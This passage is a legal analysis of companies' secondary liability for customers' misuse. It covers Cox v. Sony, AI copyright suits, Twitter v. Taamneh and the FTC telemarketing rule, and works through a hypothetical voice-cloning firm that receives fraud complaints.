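Copyright claims based only on an AI company's knowledge of its users' infringement have had little success. In 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let the publisher Ziff Davis pursue such a claim against OpenAI under an "actual or constructive knowledge" standard (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim based on OpenAI's alleged circumvention*, 2025). After *Cox*, Ziff Davis, the New York Times and the Daily News gave up their claims that OpenAI had materially contributed to infringement by users. In August 2026 Stein permanently dismissed the newspapers' claims and refused to let them add new theories against Microsoft (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, 2026).

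Plaintiffs have done better when they could point to something the company did to encourage infringement. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo. The studios allege that MiniMax advertised with clips of their characters and sponsored tutorials on making videos such as "Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in the park", according to the law firm Offit Kurman. In May a judge refused to dismiss the case, finding that the studios had plausibly alleged "intentional acts of direct and secondary infringement" (MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026)).

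The same month, a judge let authors pursue a claim against the chipmaker NVIDIA over scripts in its AI toolkit. The toolkit had many lawful uses, but the scripts allegedly only downloaded and prepared a dataset that included pirated books. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) explains that the scripts could therefore plausibly count as a service tailored to infringement. The ruling suggests that a company cannot always avoid liability for a harmful feature by putting it inside a useful product. A Barack Obama voice simulator inside a general voice-cloning service might pose a similar problem, if copyright's test applied to voices.

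Courts disagree about whether a company is liable when it ignores specific complaints. Six days after *Cox*, a federal judge in Los Angeles let a photographer proceed with claims that X had done nothing about more than 100 notices, reasoning that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. In August, another judge of the same court dismissed a claim that YouTube had knowingly left some infringing videos online. eBay had won a similar ruling against the same plaintiff in July, according to *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim* on Eric Goldman's blog. The YouTube ruling is easier to reconcile with *Cox* than the X ruling is, since the Supreme Court treated inaction as insufficient even when a company knows about the infringement. But the YouTube and eBay rulings are weak precedents because the plaintiff had no lawyer and eBay had removed the listings he reported.

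### How far Cox extends beyond copyright

*Cox* is a copyright ruling, so it does not decide when a company is liable for a customer's fraud. Lyons, who supports the ruling, accepts that it creates no general requirement of intent, but lawyers are already trying to extend it.

Trademark law is the most likely place for *Cox* to spread. Under a 1982 Supreme Court decision, a supplier is liable if it keeps serving someone whom it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing a trademark. Bernstein, Bannigan and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Contributory Trademark Infringement After Cox Communications* (2026) that this standard can hardly survive unchanged, because judges created contributory liability in both copyright and trademark law, and the Court has described the trademark version as narrower. In July a federal judge in Washington mentioned *Cox* when dismissing a trademark claim against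 a landlord, but did not decide whether its test applied. The Supreme Court has also cited *Cox* in a patent case, *Hikma v. Amarin*, for the principle that inducement requires active steps.

Thomas's reasoning rests on Congress's silence, so it is weakest where lawmakers have expressly covered suppliers. It is a greater threat to the FTC's doctrine of means and instrumentalities. Section 5 of the FTC Act does not mention people who help others to deceive, so a supplier could argue that courts should not extend the section to such people without proof of intent. The FTC could reply that the Supreme Court approved the doctrine in 1922.

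### Twitter v. Taamneh

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) is a closer guide to fraud cases than *Cox* is, because the Supreme Court based it on the general law of aiding and abetting. In 2017 a gunman killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul, and ISIS claimed responsibility. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an American anti-terrorism law, alleging that the companies knew ISIS used their services to recruit and raise money but did too little to stop it.

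The Court ruled unanimously for the companies. Knowing that ISIS was among their users did not make them liable, because aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrongdoing itself. The companies had offered ISIS the same service as everyone else, and the family had not shown that the gunman used it to plan the attack. In a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, the Court compared the companies to "bystanders, watching passively", and found no duty to "terminate customers after discovering" that they were using the service for illicit purposes.

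The Court left open the possibility that a company providing an ordinary service could be liable. It treated knowledge and assistance as partly interchangeable, so a supplier that helps more directly can be liable on weaker proof of what it knew. It also left room for a different result where another law requires the company to act. A statute requiring voice-cloning firms to investigate complaints might therefore help a victim's case even if the statute itself gave her no right to sue.

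In 2025 the Court again ruled unanimously for suppliers, rejecting Mexico's claim that American gunmakers had aided dealers who sold to traffickers. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* notes that Justice Sotomayor relied on both cases in *Cox*.

### Substantial assistance to telemarketers

The FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule already forbids anyone to give "substantial assistance or support" to a seller or telemarketer if they know, or consciously avoid knowing, that the recipient is breaking the rule's main provisions. The help must be more than casual or incidental. When the FTC wrote the rule in 1995, it first proposed to cover anyone who "should have known", but settled on conscious avoidance after businesses objected.

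The FTC brought its first consumer protection case against an internet-telephone company under this provision. Globex Telecom had supplied phone service to Educare, which allegedly used illegal robocalls to sell a worthless service for lowering credit card interest rates. The FTC and the state of Ohio alleged that Globex knew, or consciously avoided knowing, what Educare was doing. In 2020 Globex and its associates settled for $2.1 million.

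In a later case, the government alleged in 2023 that XCast Labs had kept carrying illegal robocalls despite repeated warnings in the form of traceback requests. Under a settlement announced in January 2024, XCast had to screen its customers and drop those that broke telemarketing law. The order included a $10 million penalty, which the government suspended because XCast could not pay.

Both companies settled, so neither case established how many warnings amount to conscious avoidance. A payment processor fought such a charge and lost. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld an order making the processor jointly liable for the full $1.7 million that a telemarketing scheme had taken. A supplier that consciously avoids the truth can therefore owe far more than it earned from the customer.

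Once a court has ordered a company to make particular checks, the FTC can rely on the order instead of proving substantial assistance again. In May 2026 a judge held another payment processor in contempt of a 2015 order and imposed a $6.5 million penalty, partly because the processor had skipped the client checks the order required (*Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026)).

### Two hundred complaints about one account

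Suppose a voice-cloning firm receives 200 complaints about calls that imitate a relative's voice and ask for bail money. Each complaint includes a voicemail, and a hidden identifier in the recordings links them all to one account. The firm has many honest customers and doesn't advertise impersonation. It keeps serving the account, whose owner then takes $5,000 from a grandmother.

The table shows whether the firm would meet each standard for liability at three stages. For comparison only, it applies the copyright test from *Cox* to fraud.

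| Standard | Before any complaint | After 200 complaints that nobody reads | After an employee confirms them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent, as in *Cox* | No | No | Probably not |
| Actual knowledge | No | No | Yes |
| Deliberate avoidance | No | Only if the firm chose not to read them | Yes |
| Reason to know | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| Negligence | If its checks were unreasonably weak | Probably | Yes |
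| Duty to obtain a consent recording | If it skipped the recording | If it skipped the recording | If it skipped the recording |

Under an intent test, the firm's advertising would matter more than the complaints. A slogan about cloning anyone's voice would count against the firm more than the 200 voicemails, although the voicemails are much better evidence that someone is committing fraud.

Once an employee confirms the complaints, the firm has actual knowledge, but the grandmother would still have to show that the firm culpably helped with the fraud. Her claim is stronger than the one in *Taamneh*, because the firm knows which account is responsible and its own model generates the voice for each call. The firm would reply that it gives every subscriber the same service. Sotomayor's point about shared connections would help the firm only if the account belonged to a reseller with many subscribers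 of its own.

The unread complaints are the hardest case. If a manager had seen the first few and told staff to delete the rest, that would be strong evidence of deliberate avoidance. The firm may only have been careless if it had nobody to read them. In either case, the FTC could argue that the firm had reason to know. The Telemarketing Sales Rule probably would not apply, because it covers campaigns to sell something or collect donations, not demands for bail. It could apply if the account were selling fake debt relief.

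The answer could also change if the 200 complaints concerned 200 different accounts. In trademark cases, some courts require knowledge of a particular wrongdoer. In *Tiffany v. eBay*, a federal appeals court ruled for eBay because it had only general knowledge that some sellers offered counterfeits. Other courts have held flea markets and landlords liable for ignoring widespread counterfeiting by their stallholders and tenants. Bernstein and colleagues expect *Cox* to weaken the flea market approach. A fraudster who opens a new account for every call would benefit from the *Tiffany* approach.

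Negligence is the only one of these standards of fault that could make the firm liable before the first complaint. But the grandmother's loss is purely financial, and courts often reject negligence claims for such losses. The firm could also cite a case in which athletes sued a web host over a site selling secretly filmed videos of them. According to the digital rights group EFF, Judge Frank Easterbrook rejected their negligence claim and compared the host with a telephone company, which does not aid and abet the sale of narcotics by phone.

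The duty to obtain a consent recording does not depend on complaints. A firm that skipped the recording broke the rule before anyone complained. If the firm obtained a recording but unknowingly accepted a good forgery, it complied, and it could ignore all 200 complaints without breaking the rule. A lawmaker who wants the firm to close the account would have to add a duty to investigate complaints.

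### What each standard encourages

Supporters of stricter standards share Ramakrishnan's worry about companies that avoid investigating. Under an actual-knowledge rule, the firm with the 200 complaints is worse off once an employee reads them. Similarly, before Cox's case reached the Supreme Court, the appeal court upheld its liability partly because Cox had traced infringements to particular subscribers, which a provider that threw the notices away would not have done.

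Liability for deliberate avoidance reduces this reward for ignorance but does not remove it, because a firm that never sets up a complaints inbox may not be avoiding knowledge of any particular fraud. Under an intent standard, knowledge alone does not create liability, so the firm can safely look for misuse but has little reason to act on what it finds. Batliner and Wilson (2026), in *What the Supreme Court Ruling in Cox. v. Sony Means*, nevertheless advise companies to keep sending warnings and acting on notices, because Cox's own efforts helped show that it did not intend infringement.

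Opponents of stricter standards fear that companies will refuse lawful customers. Suppose a firm earns $240 a year from each account, and a fraudulent account takes $5,000 from a victim. If the firm must repay every fraud, it will close any account with more than a 4.8% chance of being fraudulent, because the expected repayment would exceed $240. If 1,000 accounts each had a 5% chance of being fraudulent, the firm would close them all, stopping about 50 fraudsters and cutting off about 950 honest customers.

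Whether that is too cautious depends on how much those customers lose. If each would lose $1,000 in value beyond the subscription price, closing an account does more good than harm only when the risk of fraud is above about 21%. The firm ignores that loss, so it would wrongly close accounts with a risk between 5% and 21%. The gap would be much smaller if honest customers could easily switch to another tool. These figures are invented, but they show why the objection is strongest for people who depend on a particular service, such as someone who has lost the ability to speak.

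A knowledge standard can also lead firms to act on complaints without checking them, as the court in Zeran's case against AOL feared. The US government, supporting Cox, similarly warned that the appeal court's rule would give internet providers "a powerful incentive to err on the side of termination". One disconnection could cut off a whole household or a hospital. A voice-cloning firm could check a complaint more easily than Cox could, because it can compare the voicemail with its own records. But if it faces liability whenever it keeps a suspect account, it may close the account without checking.

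### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Researchers could use *Cox* to test Sotomayor's prediction by comparing how many piracy notices internet providers passed on, and how many repeat infringers they disconnected, before and after March 2026. If both numbers fell sharply while providers received as many notices as before, fear of liability had probably been driving what they did. If little changed, the safe harbour mattered less than she thought. The results would be a weaker guide to voice cloning, where a firm may also worry about getting a reputation for helping criminals.

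Researchers could measure wrongful refusals by randomly sampling accounts that voice-cloning firms closed after complaints and checking how many belonged to honest customers. They would also need a sample of accounts that the firms kept open despite complaints, because counting only the closures would make any strict rule look bad. In an experiment, they could send firms genuine and false complaints about test accounts and record which complaints the firms investigated.

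The Telemarketing Sales Rule has applied its middle standard, conscious avoidance, for about 30 years, so its history should be useful too. The FTC could ask internet-telephone companies and payment processors how many customers they refused before and after cases such as the one against Globex, and how many of those customers turned out to be lawful. If suppliers refused few honest businesses and illegal calls fell, that would support extending the standard to voice-cloning firms. If they refused many honest businesses, that would strengthen the case for listing specific precautions instead. If they mostly stopped keeping records that could prove what they knew, regulators would also have a reason to require those records.
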